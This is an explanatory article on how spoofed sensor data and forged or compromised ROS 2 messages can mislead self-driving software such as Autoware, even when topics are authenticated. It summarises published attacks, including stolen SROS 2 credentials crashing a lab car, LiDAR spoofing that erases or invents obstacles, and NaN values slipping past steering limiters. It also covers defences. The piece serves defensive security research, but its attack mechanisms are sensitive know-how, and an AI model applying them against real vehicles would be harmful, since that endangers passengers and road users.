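# Spoofed sensor and command messages in self-driving cars: why authenticated topics do not guarantee safe behaviour

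## How do the parts of a self-driving car exchange messages?

The software of a self-driving car is a set of separate programs. One detects other vehicles in camera images, one works out where the car is, one chooses a path and a speed, and one turns that path into steering and braking. Each depends on messages from the others. A spoofed message is one with deliberately false content, such as a pedestrian who is not there or a brake command that no planning program requested. Cryptographic authentication can show which credential was used to send a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the content is true or that the car can safely act on it.

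Companies such as Waymo and Tesla do not let outsiders inspect their driving software (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026, *LLMSec-AV*), so published research relies on open-source systems. The most complete of these is Autoware, which the company TIER IV first developed and the Autoware Foundation now maintains. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) describes it as widely used in research, prototyping and real deployments. The details below come from Autoware 2.0.0 in its default setup, and outsiders cannot check how closely the commercial systems resemble it.

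### Nodes, topics and message types

Autoware's programs, called nodes, exchange messages through ROS 2 (the Robot Operating System, version 2), which usually sends them using a lower-level messaging standard called DDS (the Data Distribution Service). A node publishes its output on a topic, a named channel, and every node that needs that output subscribes to the topic. ROS 2's *About Topics* describes this scheme as "strongly-typed" and "anonymous", and states that a topic can have any number of publishers and subscribers, including none. In Autoware, for example, the localisation and planning components both publish on a topic called `/diagnostics`.

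Anonymity makes the system easy to extend, because a developer can swap one object detector for another without changing the planner. But a subscriber receives any message sent under the right topic name, ordinarily without checking which node sent it. Haque and colleagues note that any program that can reach the DDS network can publish messages unless the operator has set up optional security features.

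"Strongly typed" means that every topic has a message type, a fixed list of fields. Autoware's *Control* type has fields for steering angle, velocity, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes), as well as several timestamps. The type guarantees that the steering angle is a 32-bit number, but not that the wheels can turn that far or that they should at the car's current speed. Autoware developers documented the valid ranges of some fields, such as 0 to 1 for the confidence of a traffic-light reading, in comments, which the computer ignores.

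A number field in a ROS 2 message can legally hold NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for calculations with no meaningful answer. Haque and colleagues show how NaN can get past a limiter in a steering controller. A simple limiter tests whether the angle is above the maximum, then whether it is below the minimum. Both tests are false for NaN, so the value passes through. Testing explicitly that the number is finite closes the gap, but someone has to notice that the test is missing, and ordinary code-checking tools are poor at finding such omissions. Haque and colleagues tried four tools on Autoware, which had 46 known weakness locations of this and other kinds. Three tools matched none of them and the fourth matched one.

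Most messages also carry a timestamp. Without one, a subscriber that keeps reading the same value cannot distinguish an unchanged road from a publisher that has stopped working. Autoware's control command has a second time field for when the car should reach the commanded state. The publisher fills in the timestamp itself, so a malicious publisher can falsify it, and even one set in good faith can be misleading. In the tests reported in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025), the sensor drivers stamped their data just before publishing it, so the timestamp was always somewhat later than the measurement.

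The message rate is the number of messages that arrive on a topic each second, measured in hertz (Hz). On He and Shi's full-size test vehicle, the cameras delivered 42 to 120 frames a second, while the LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, delivered 10 scans a second. Downstream nodes need not run at the same rate as either sensor. According to Autoware's *Task scheduling*, many of them run on a timer. At each tick, the node takes the newest input messages, processes them, and publishes the result.

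Messages sent at a high rate can still carry old information. On a vehicle running Autoware, He and Shi measured an average of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision, of which passing messages between nodes took 369. At 64 km/h, the car travels about 9 metres in 522 milliseconds. They cut the total to 290 milliseconds by replacing the messaging layer with their own, which lets nodes on one computer share memory.

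### A stop sign, from camera to brakes

Take a car that approaches a stop sign at 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. It would be natural to assume that the camera reads the sign. In Autoware it does not. Autoware's *Perception component design* gives the detectors twelve object classes, among them car, pedestrian, animal and "unknown", and a stop sign is not one of them. The sign is in the map. Under the mapping rules in Autoware's *Stop line*, the mapmaker draws a line across the lane where vehicles must stop and links it to a record of the sign. The planner looks for that link. (In a system that did read signs by camera, the detected sign would be one more message for the planner to rely on.)

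At this junction, the car uses its camera to find other road users. The camera publishes its images on a topic, and detectors search them for vehicles and people, often together with the LiDAR's points. A tracker gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity, another node predicts where it will go, and the resulting list goes to the planner.

Meanwhile, the localisation nodes work out where the car is by matching the LiDAR scan against a stored three-dimensional map and combining the result with the car's measured motion. Autoware's *Localization component design* puts the error of this method at about 10 centimetres, compared with about 10 metres for plain satellite positioning. It requires at least 50 position messages a second, which at 10 metres per second means at least one every 20 centimetres. These messages matter most for the stop sign because the stop line has a fixed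 place in the map, so the planner's distance to it depends entirely on where localisation puts the car.

The planner then prepares the stop. Autoware's *Stop Line* describes a module that finds where the planned path crosses the line. The module places a stop point before that crossing, at a distance along the path equal to the length from the car's rear axle to its front, plus a margin, because the software measures the car's position at the rear axle. It sets all speeds beyond the stop point to zero. Once the car has stood still for a set time, the module lifts this restriction.

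The planner outputs a trajectory, a list of positions and speeds for the near future. In Autoware's *Planning component design*, it usually covers 10 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, or about a hundred points. If the stop point is 25 metres ahead, steady braking from 10 metres per second requires a deceleration of v²/2d = 100/50 = 2 metres per second squared and takes 5 seconds. The speed therefore falls by 0.2 metres per second from one point to the next for roughly the first fifty points, then stays at zero. A validator node checks the trajectory before the controller receives it.

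The controller compares the trajectory with the car's current position and speed and calculates a steering angle and an acceleration, here about −2 metres per second squared. It does this every 0.03 seconds, according to Autoware's */control/command/control_cmd*, the specification of the command topic. Ishii describes two feedback loops. In the inner loop, the vehicle reports its state to the controller, which corrects the next command. In the outer loop, the same state goes back to perception and from there to the planner. A false value anywhere in these loops also affects the next round of messages. Even when no values are false, the loops are not exact. In Ishii's simulations, the car reached its target points to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed.

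The command passes through a gate node before it leaves the driving software. Autoware's *Vehicle interface design* shows that, besides the controller's commands, this node takes commands from a joystick, an external source, and the handler for minimal risk manoeuvres, which are fallback actions such as pulling over. Many cars accept pedal positions rather than accelerations. For these cars, a converter looks up the brake value that gives the requested deceleration at the current speed, using what Autoware's *Vehicle interface* calls a brake map. The vehicle interface sends that value to the car's electronics, and the brakes engage.

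The main topics on this route are the following, most of them also in Autoware's *Node diagram*:

| Publisher | Content | Topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object recognition | Road users and debris, with predicted paths | `/perception/object_recognition/objects` |
| Localisation | The car's position and velocity | `/localization/kinematic_state` |
| Planner | Path and speed for about 10 seconds | `/planning/trajectory` |
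| Controller, through the gate | Steering angle, speed, acceleration | `/control/command/control_cmd` |
| Converter, where the car needs one | Accelerator, brake and steering values | `/control/command/actuation_cmd` |

### The CAN bus

The last stretch, from the driving computer to the brakes, often runs over the CAN bus (Controller Area Network), the shared network inside the vehicle. Bosch released it in 1986 to simplify the wiring between a car's electronic control units, the small computers that run parts such as the engine, brakes and steering. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 150 papers on CAN security, describes how it works. All the units share two wires, with no central master. Each message, or frame, carries an identifier and a few bytes of data, and units use the identifiers to select the frames they need, so CAN too is a publish-subscribe system. When two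 units start to transmit at the same time, the frame with the lower identifier goes first.

Each identifier typically belongs to one control unit, but the original standard does not enforce this, and a frame has no field that proves who sent it. The bus's error detection catches electrical noise but not a well-formed frame from the wrong sender. In Serag and colleagues' model, even the weakest attacker, who controls only the software on one unit and obeys every rule of the bus, can choose both the identifier and the data. This weakness was tolerable while the network was sealed inside the car, but phone apps, Wi-Fi and cellular links have since given outsiders ways in.

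Serag and colleagues argue against abandoning CAN as beyond repair. They find that several defences of message integrity work well, that most of CAN's weaknesses come from causes common to any shared wire or any vehicle, and that none of the remaining gaps in its defences has a cause unique to CAN. Most of the problems also occur in the three newer buses they examined.

### End-to-end driving systems

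Some newer systems replace much of this pipeline with a neural network that learns to drive from examples. In the extreme case, called end-to-end driving, a single network turns sensor data directly into a path. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* allows for such networks, but the rule-based planner is still the default. Users can instead select the learned Diffusion Planner at launch, which replaces only part of the pipeline and still gets its list of tracked objects from the perception nodes. A separate package, which the standard launch files leave out, maps six camera images directly to trajectories.

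A network of that last kind publishes no object list on a topic, so nobody can falsify one, and a checking program has none to compare with the LiDAR data. Camera images still come in, and a controller still sends out steering and braking commands.

### Where falsehood can enter

False content can enter this chain through the physical signal that reaches a sensor, through a message between programs, or through a command to the actuators.

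Sensor spoofing means manipulating the light, radio or other signal that a sensor receives so that it reports something false. The sensor and its software may be working perfectly, and the resulting message may carry a valid credential. Authentication can't detect the falsehood because it was already in the signal before the message was created.

When a program sends false data to another program, the message itself contains the false content, such as an invented object, a shifted position, or a map without its stop line. Some messages between programs originate outside the car. For example, Autoware's *Perception* includes a topic for traffic-light states from external systems, which a node merges with the states detected from camera images.

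A false command can reach the brakes through the command topic or the CAN bus below it, even when the camera data, position estimate and plan are all correct.

Researchers tend to study one of these at a time. Haque and colleagues look at messages inside the driving software and leave out physical sensor spoofing, while Serag and colleagues cover only devices on the bus and leave out attacks on sensors from outside. A defence that works well against the attacks studied in one area may be irrelevant to those studied in another.

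The field also separates safety from security, and each has its own engineering standards. Safety means preventing harm from faults, such as a worn cable, a software bug or a sensor blinded by low sun, while security means preventing harm from adversaries. The same event can be a fault or an attack. Autoware's documentation lists laser beams at the LiDAR's own frequency among the conditions that can make localisation unstable. Another car's scanner might produce these by accident, and a safety engineer can estimate how often that will happen and design for it. The estimate doesn't help against an adversary, who chooses when and where to interfere. The same documentation makes it a precondition that "Input data is not defective" and that timestamps are exact. A safety engineer can reasonably assume this, since tests can show how often sensors and clocks fail, but a security engineer can't,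 because an attacker may falsify the data or the timestamps.

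## What does an authenticated message prove, and what does it leave open?

The obvious defence against false messages between programs is to let only known programs publish. DDS Security, a companion standard to DDS, provides for this, and the SROS 2 tools enable and configure it in ROS 2. When the setup is correct, an accepted message proves that its sender held a valid credential, that the car's operator had given that credential permission to publish on the topic, and that nobody altered the message on the way. The content can still be wrong. For example, a localisation node can encrypt and send a position ten metres from the true one, and the message will pass every check.

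### Certificates, permissions and encryption

The DDS Security standard defines five plug-ins, and ROS 2 uses the ones for authentication, access control and cryptography. ROS 2 leaves out the other two, logging and data tagging, because the standard makes them optional and some DDS products therefore lack them (Fazzari, 2019, *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*).

For authentication, each DDS participant (one party on the network) has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it shares. A certificate authority, usually run by the system's owner, signs a certificate that ties the public key to a name such as `/front/camera`. When two participants connect, each checks the other's certificate against its own copy of the authority's certificate. A participant that passes has proved that it holds the private key belonging to that name.

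Access control adds two files, which an authority also signs. The governance file sets rules for the whole network, such as whether participants must encrypt their messages. The permissions file lists the topics that one named participant may publish or subscribe to. If the camera's permissions file covers only image topics, other participants will reject a brake command sent with the camera's credential, even if the credential is valid.

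ROS 2 protects messages with AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts a message and computes a short tag from the result and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the message if the two tags differ. Someone who changes a message in transit can't produce the matching tag without the key.

| Mechanism | What a successful check proves | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity certificate | The sender holds the private key that belongs to a name | Which program is using the key, and on whose behalf |
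| Signed permissions file | The authority allowed that name to publish on the topic | Whether the holder uses the permission honestly, or still needs it |
| Encryption and integrity tag | Nobody without the key read or changed the message on the way | Whether the content was right when the sender wrote it |

Commands raise a further problem, because a command is neither true nor false. A large steering angle may be exactly what the controller computed and still be dangerous at motorway speed. Whether the car can safely carry out the command depends on its speed, the road and the traffic, and the cryptographic checks do not cover any of these.

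The name on a certificate can also identify a sender less precisely than it seems to. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) says that each running process normally has one participant, so nodes loaded into the same process share an identity. Operators can also give an identity a broader scope. The ROS 2 design article on enclaves, the sets of security files behind each identity, lists a process, a user account, a robot and a whole swarm as possible scopes. With one enclave per robot, a valid credential proves only that a message came from some program on that robot.

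The scope of a credential also limits the damage if it leaks. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) contrasts Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot, which has separate keys for each device, with Unitree's robots, which have had credential weaknesses across the whole fleet.

All this applies to DDS, which is still the default messaging system in ROS 2. Since 2025, ROS 2 has also supported Zenoh at the same level, and ROS 2's *Setting up security* shows how to create keys and certificates for Zenoh with the same tools.

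### How a valid message can be false

Authentication works well against a rogue participant but does little against a compromised node. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) covers both attackers in its analysis of Autoware. A rogue participant is not authorized to join the network, and an enforced security policy keeps it out. A compromised node has a real credential and publishes correctly formatted messages on its assigned topics, but the values in them are out of date, inconsistent or invented.

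An attacker who steals a program's credential can send messages that other nodes accept as coming from that program. Errors in access control can have a similar effect by letting a node publish on topics the operator meant to exclude it from.

Some false messages involve no adversary. The late timestamps in He and Shi's tests would be just as late with SROS 2 switched on, although the messages carrying them would be authenticated. Uncompromised camera driver software will sign whatever data it receives from a camera that has been fooled, and other cars can send certified but false messages by radio. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) showed that, on a real robot arm running SROS 2, authenticated reports of the arm's movements could differ from its actual movements even though nobody had stolen a credential.

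After authentication, the next defence is any check the subscriber makes on the message's content. Haque and colleagues counted 2,274 validation checks in Autoware's 185 packages. Of these, 1,789 compare a number with a limit, 22 test whether data is late or out of date, and 6 test whether a number is valid. A limit on steering angle catches only impossible angles, so it misses a possible angle sent at the wrong moment.

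### Stolen credentials on a laboratory car

*Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (Sakib, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker can do with someone else's credentials. The test used a Quanser QCar2, a small laboratory car, on a route with four stop signs. A camera sent images to a detector, the detector reported stop signs to a control node, and the control node sent commands to the program that drives the motors. Each node had its own enclave, and SROS 2 enforced security between them.

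Authentication stopped a second vehicle on the same network from even listing the protected topics when it had no credentials. Once the vehicle had copies of the credentials, it could list the topics and publish on them, and the other nodes accepted its messages as legitimate.

The attackers' node then published false messages at 60 Hz on one topic at a time. False commands made the car brake in one trial although the way ahead was clear, and in another made it accelerate suddenly and crash at high speed. False steering values made it turn abruptly and leave its path. False stop-sign reports made it stop too early in one trial and fail to stop at a real sign in another. None of these messages failed authentication, nor should they have, because each carried a valid credential with permission to publish.

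These trials show that such outcomes are possible, but provide little evidence of how likely they are. Sakib and colleagues report one outcome for each type of false message and no success rates, and they tested each type in isolation. Their simple controller braked when the reported distance to a sign was short enough, and they describe no counterpart to Autoware's gate node between the controller and the motors. The stop-sign results are the hardest to apply to a full-size system, because Autoware takes its stop signs from the map. Every trial used a message rate of 60 Hz, so the experiment can't show how much the rate contributed.

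Sakib and colleagues sensibly conclude that operators need to protect the files that contain the keys, and that subscribers should also check whether values are physically plausible, since the credential doesn't show that they are correct.

### Permissions that outlast their withdrawal

The QCar2's access control worked as designed. In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022), Deng, Xu and colleagues looked for cases in which ROS 2's access control does not. They used a model checker, a program that searches the possible states of a simplified system for any that break a given rule. ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, far too many to search directly, so they reduced the communication part to 23 key functions and modelled a system with two nodes and two topics.

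They gave the checker six rules. One is that a participant's actual right to publish must always match the right that the owner declared. If pub(i, j) is 1 when the owner allows node i to publish on topic j and 0 otherwise, and ppub(i, j) is the participant's actual right, then pub(i, j) = ppub(i, j) must hold for every node and topic at every moment. The checker found states in which the two differed. Every violation the method reports can really occur, but the method doesn't find all violations, so a clean result would not have proved SROS 2 secure.

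Deng and colleagues traced the violations to four flaws, which were present in all three ROS 2 releases they examined:

- When the owner issued a new permissions file, SROS 2 did not revoke the old one, whose signature remained valid. A node could therefore keep rights that the owner had withdrawn.
- DDS loaded permissions only when a participant started. A node that kept running also kept its old rights.
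- The default settings signed some network traffic without encrypting it, which exposed who was publishing and subscribing to what.
- Permissions files were readable, and many of those in official ROS 2 projects also listed the rights of other nodes.

Deng and colleagues experimented with a fleet of robots, one of them malicious. In a physical test with three small TurtleBots in a warehouse scenario, the malicious robot used rights it should have lost to report false positions for another robot. The central controller planned that robot's route from the false position, and the robot drove into walls and other robots. When they switched on the robot's own obstacle avoidance, it stopped moving instead, because the avoidance function contradicted the controller's commands. This local check prevented the collisions without any change to the cryptography because it did not depend on the false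 messages.

The repairs were smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. Deng and colleagues write there that the latest SROS 2 version includes the suggested mitigation, but the body of the paper shows that the ROS 2 maintainers had only added instructions to the testing release for revoking certificates by hand. No complete, automatic solution existed. For permissions that load only at start-up, Deng and colleagues suggest making all participants leave and rejoin after each change, but report no fix. Developers had written patches for the unencrypted traffic, but the maintainers had not merged them. Permissions files that contain too much can be fixed without a patch, by writing them more carefully.

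The DDS Foundation (2024) has since announced that version 1.2 of the underlying standard, DDS Security, supports certificate revocation, expiry and changes in access rights. The specification is published on the Object Management Group (OMG) page *DDS-SECURITY*. A participant can check a list of revoked certificates or query an online server to find out whether a certificate is still valid. According to OMG's *DDS Security Avatar*, a record of changes to the standard, the governance file can set each of these checks to automatic, required or ignored. A car benefits only if its DDS product includes the feature and its operator turns it on. A stored list seems the better fit for cars, since they can't always reach an online server.

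The two revocation flaws probably cause fewer everyday problems in a single car than in a fleet of robots, whose permissions change with their tasks. The programs inside a car can keep the same permissions for months. But the most likely reason to withdraw a permission is that a program can no longer be trusted, and in that case the withdrawal has to work.

Sakib and colleagues also cite a weakness in the default handling of certificates. If a single authority handles both identities and permissions, nodes could accept permissions files that the owner never approved. ROS 2 supports separate authorities, but according to its documentation, the same certificate often serves for both.

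### Permissions wider than the job

If an attacker takes over one program even though the credentials are safe and the access control has no flaws, the damage depends on what that program's permissions cover. Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues examined this in *AVGuardian* (2020), using Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They assumed that authentication worked and that the attacker had complete control of one module. They found few excess permissions at the level of topics, but 581 inside the messages.

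Some Apollo messages have dozens of fields, and permission to publish or read a topic covers all of them. Hong and colleagues wrote a program that traces how each module uses each field across about 400,000 lines of code. The modules never used 520 (69%) of the 749 fields they received. Of the 203 fields they published, they copied 61 (30%) from other messages. A module that only passes a value on has no reason to change it, but topic-level permissions can't stop it from doing so.

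The worst error for such a tool would be to mark a field as unused when a module needs it, because the defence would then cut off data the car depends on. Hong and colleagues checked the results against recorded drives, random inputs and the code. They found no such errors, but the tool had missed three excess permissions.

They judged nine cases important for safety or privacy. In Apollo's simulator, a compromised satellite-positioning or LiDAR driver changed values that it should only have copied. The vehicle ahead disappeared from the car's view or seemed to be in another lane, and the car ran into it. In another case, the messages exposed the car's identification number to programs that did not need it. Baidu's developers confirmed that the attacks were valid under the stated assumptions, and attributed the excess to a message format kept deliberately liberal to encourage outside contributions.

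The defence, also named AVGuardian, works in the messaging layer, so developers don't have to change the modules. Before sending a message to a subscriber, it blanks the fields that the subscriber does not use. Where an intermediate module only copies a field, the original publisher signs the value and the final subscriber verifies the signature. If verification fails, the subscriber fetches the latest value from the original publisher. The signed value also includes a timestamp, so a compromised module can't pass off an old value as new.

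With these checks, the average time from a position message to the resulting control command rose from 110 milliseconds to 118, and the worst case was 138. (In their introduction, Hong and colleagues give the increase as 10 milliseconds.) At 10 metres per second, a car travels 8 centimetres in the extra 8 milliseconds, and 28 centimetres in the extra 28 milliseconds of the worst case. Most of the added time came from signing, which took about 1.75 milliseconds per field, while verification took 0.1. The prototype used 1,024-bit RSA keys, which are too short by current standards. A version built now would need longer keys, which take more time, or a faster type of signature.

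Old values were harder to recognise. In the test designed to be the hardest, the attacker repeated the value just before the current one. For position messages, the setting that caught 99% of these repeats also rejected 5.5% of fresh messages. Autoware requires 50 position messages a second, so a car would lose almost three good ones every second. But reproducing the simulated attack in which a vehicle seems to change lanes required values at least four seconds old, and the check caught these without error.

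AVGuardian can't verify the other 142 published fields, because the modules compute those values themselves and there is no earlier, signed value to compare them with. A perception module that reports a nonexistent pedestrian, for example, writes only to fields it is supposed to fill.

### What authentication is worth

Authentication is still useful. Gerardo Pardo, co-chair of the DDS special interest group, called protecting data "the first step" to securing a distributed system, the DDS Foundation reported. Pardo works for a company that sells DDS software, but the evidence supports his remark. On the QCar2, a vehicle without credentials could not find the topics.

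Permissions also reduce what each insider can do. Apollo has 20 modules and 71 topics, which makes 1,420 module-topic pairs. Without access control, a false message could come through any of them. If each topic had exactly one authorised publisher, that number would fall to 71, or 5%. The real number is higher because some topics need several publishers, but most of the reduction would remain. A compromised detector could still report a pedestrian who isn't there, and the planner might brake in response, but the detector could no longer send a throttle command directly.

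Authentication is also a mature technology, unlike many of the alternatives. Sabouri rated defences for robot dogs on a nine-point scale of technological readiness. Protections for communication scored 7 to 9, while most defences against manipulated perception scored 3 to 5. Robot dogs differ from cars but share much of the same software.

Authentication does not provide a good way to trace a false message to its sender. Deng and colleagues point out that ROS 2 messages carry no information about their publisher and that SROS 2 keeps no log. Even when an engineer can see that a false position arrived on an authenticated topic, it may be difficult to work out which authorised program sent it, and therefore whose certificate to revoke.

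### Performance cost and use

*Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) reported that, on a wired network, SROS 2 almost doubled the delay in some cases and could reduce throughput considerably. A VPN, an encrypted tunnel between computers, added less overhead in most cases. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because both ROS 2 and the DDS products have changed. In their 2022 tests on TurtleBots, Deng and colleagues found that SROS 2 did not significantly increase processor load. Without it, navigation used 42.5% of the processor and exploration used 45.2%.

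Deng and colleagues' own remedy encrypts each message separately for its intended recipients, so that a node with outdated rights can neither read it nor pass as an authorised sender. This added more overhead, delaying each message by about 4 milliseconds and raising the processor load of the two tasks to 62.9% and 72.3%. They expected that rewriting the code from Python into C++, a faster language, would reduce the load.

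How much security delays a message depends partly on the message's size. In tests on a medical system, *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) found that DDS Security added a fixed amount of work per message, which increased the delay of small messages and was especially noticeable at 32 bytes. In the 2018 tests, however, the delay from encryption grew with packet size. A car sends both small steering commands, about 33 times a second, and large camera images. Measurements on a complete driving system would show the delay in a car better than either set of tests.

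ROS 2 leaves security off by default, even on a machine that already has all the necessary files. Sakib and colleagues cite studies where developers turned the protections off because of the delay, and surveys where developers put performance or convenience ahead of security. Difficulty of use is another barrier. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022), which presents ROS 2's security tools and tests them on a TurtleBot, argues that security in robotics will suffer badly if it isn't usable. Outsiders can't tell how many commercial self-driving cars authenticate their internal topics.

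Setting up permissions for Autoware would be a substantial job. Haque and colleagues found 500 publishers and 248 subscriptions in its code, and someone has to decide which of them each credential should cover. Fazzari's design includes a tool that works out the required permissions from a running system. The tool may miss some topics that matter in an emergency, because an ordinary drive never uses them. If the permissions file omits the topic for a minimal risk manoeuvre, access control will block a legitimate request to pull over. Operators need to run the emergency functions while recording permissions and again after enforcing them.

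A setup mistake can also go unnoticed. By default, a node that can't find its security files starts anyway, without protection. Nodes with security enabled won't communicate with it, so a single misconfigured node is soon noticed. But if the same mistake affects every node, they all start unprotected and exchange messages normally, and the car drives as usual. According to the ROS 2 documentation, setting `ROS_SECURITY_STRATEGY` to `Enforce` prevents a node from starting without valid security files.

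## How does a false picture of the road lead to a dangerous manoeuvre?

The planner's only information about the road comes from the messages it receives. If they describe a lorry parked in the lane, the planner will stop behind it or steer around it, whether or not the lorry exists. Most of the evidence on the resulting manoeuvres comes from sensor spoofing, but the planner would respond in the same way if a compromised node had written the lorry directly into the object list.

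### Five kinds of error

A false object in the car's path usually makes the planner brake. A 2022 survey, *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*, says that a hard stop can hurt the passengers or cause a rear-end collision, and that a false object at a junction can keep the car waiting through a green light while traffic builds up behind it.

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) caused such stops in a real car running Autoware, using mirrors that made the LiDAR detect objects that weren't there. In every successful trial, Autoware worked as designed and its planner stopped the car, but where the car stopped depended on when the phantom appeared. When the phantom appeared only a few metres away, the car stopped with a violent jolt around the middle of its turn. When it appeared earlier, the car stopped just after entering the turn, and when it appeared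 earlier still, the car stopped on the approach for no reason that a following driver could see. The car was travelling at 8 km/h in dry weather with one family of LiDAR, so we can't tell from these trials how it would behave on a faster road.

A planner does not slow down for a real object that is missing from its picture of the road. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on a vehicle driven by an older version of Autoware. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car. When laser interference erased the mock car from the LiDAR data, the software switched from following an obstacle to driving forward, and the vehicle hit the mock car. In another test, the interference added a non-existent wall to the data, and the vehicle stopped in front of it and stayed there. Sato and colleagues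 kept the first test to 5 km/h to protect the site and its equipment, and ran the second at 15 km/h, the most the test road allowed.

A wrong distance can make the planner brake without need if an object seems too close, or brake late if it seems too far away. Cars that use stereo cameras calculate distance by finding the same point in two images. If the cameras are B metres apart, the focal length is f pixels and the point shifts by d pixels between the images, its distance is Z = fB/d. On a striped fence, several shifts match about equally well, and the software can pick the wrong one.

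Sara Rampazzi's team at the University of Florida, working with two Japanese universities, found this weakness in every type of stereo software they tested, both conventional algorithms and AI models. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the university's announcement, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026). The perception system then misjudged part of that vehicle as close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The announcement gives no error sizes or success rates. Rampazzi stresses that regular patterns also occur naturally, so this is a safety problem even without an attacker.

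The team's defence for conventional algorithms recognises repeated patterns and keeps the software from selecting a wrong match. If the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the distance B between the cameras is 0.3 metres, a shift of 15 pixels means the object is 20 metres away, and a shift of 20 pixels means it is 15 metres away. Software that finds both matches equally good could report the distance as uncertain and rely on another sensor.

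Other results on stereo depth are mixed. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) reports that a printed texture covering an object caused a complete driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. But Xing, Cao and colleagues found in *DepthVanish* that repeated textures that worked well in digital tests performed poorly as physical patches.

A misread sign matters only if the planner depends on the reading. The small QCar2 depended on its reading of stop signs, but Autoware uses stop lines stored in its map. Traffic lights are different because no map can store their current colour. A car that reads red as green may enter the junction in front of crossing traffic. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 121 papers, note that researchers have mostly tested stop signs and know much less about the consequences of misreading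 other signs.

If the car's estimate of its own position is wrong, the planner plans from the wrong place on a correct map. Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms Behind NDT-Based Localization Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Driving*, simulated this with Autoware in left-hand traffic, at speeds up to 36 km/h. Altered LiDAR data gradually moved the estimated position ahead of the true one. With a 4.9-metre error, the car began a right turn too early and entered the opposing lane. With a 6.4-metre error, it drove onto the pavement during a left turn and stopped there after detecting guardrails and plants. In both runs, the software placed the car past the stop line at a traffic light before the car had reached it, so the car didn't stop at the line.

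The car uses its own estimated position to place detected objects on the map, so an error in that estimate also misplaces other road users and their predicted paths.

### Following an error through the system

Zhang, Luo and colleagues developed the System Error Propagation Graph to show how a sensor error can lead to a manoeuvre. Each node (here a point in a diagram, not a program) represents interference with a sensor, an error in a component, or a physical consequence such as a collision. Arrows join the nodes, and an error passes along an arrow only if that arrow's condition holds. One arrow can start from several nodes because sensor fusion, for example, combines errors from a camera and a LiDAR. The graph is therefore a directed hypergraph, G = (V, T), where V is the set of nodes and T is the set of transitions, drawn as arrows.

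The nodes also have ratings. Precision describes how closely the error matches what the attacker intended. Continuity describes whether the error appears in one frame, in several with gaps, or in every frame. Other ratings describe how far the error exceeds ordinary faults and how close to the car it takes effect. By default, an error keeps its ratings as it passes along an arrow, but some components change them. If interference works in fewer than 90% of frames, its continuity is at most medium. A tracker can raise this to high because it is built to bridge short gaps.

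The main worked example is a LiDAR that reports a nonexistent vehicle. On the direct path through the graph, the detector reports a vehicle just ahead and the planner brakes hard. The planner brakes hard only if the false vehicle is close, and a close vehicle is difficult to fake with lasers. A real vehicle at short range produces a dense cloud of points across a wide angle, but laser interference can falsify only a limited number of points across a narrow one. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider false objects within 5 metres particularly hard to create against modern sensors and detectors.

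The longer path begins with a moving false vehicle at medium range. If it appears in enough successive frames, the tracker accepts it and assigns it a velocity. The prediction node then projects its future trajectory. If that trajectory crosses the car's own, the planner may brake hard to avoid a predicted conflict close to the car, even though the false vehicle is still some way off.

The closer the predicted conflict, the harder the car must brake. From 10 metres per second, stopping within 5 metres takes a deceleration of v²/2d = 10 metres per second squared, roughly the limit of good tyres on a dry road. Stopping within 30 metres takes only 1.7 metres per second squared. A planner that brakes only as hard as the predicted conflict requires would respond to many such false alarms by slowing gently, which also gives the false object time to disappear.

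Zhang, Luo and colleagues judge the longer path feasible with existing equipment, but they inferred this from published results and did not test it on a car. The direct path may be more practical than their graph suggests. Mirrors return the LiDAR's own pulses, so the limits on lasers don't apply to them. In the trials by Yahia and colleagues, some phantoms first appeared within a few metres.

For each attack, two experts independently drew a graph by hand and then settled their differences. Fifteen researchers in vehicle security each checked a graph of a paper they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated it correct or largely correct on every measure of accuracy. Only 53% were satisfied with how the graph handled uncertainty. The graphs contain no probabilities, so a path from sensor to collision shows that an error can cause a collision under the stated conditions, but not how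 often it will.

### Why many errors die out

Some false data is never detected as an object. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) replayed false LiDAR points from an earlier kind of attack into Apollo, and its detector reported no obstacle. There were far fewer points than a real vehicle at 7 metres would produce, and they covered a much narrower angle. Later attacks overcame this by exploiting how the detectors had learned to recognise objects.

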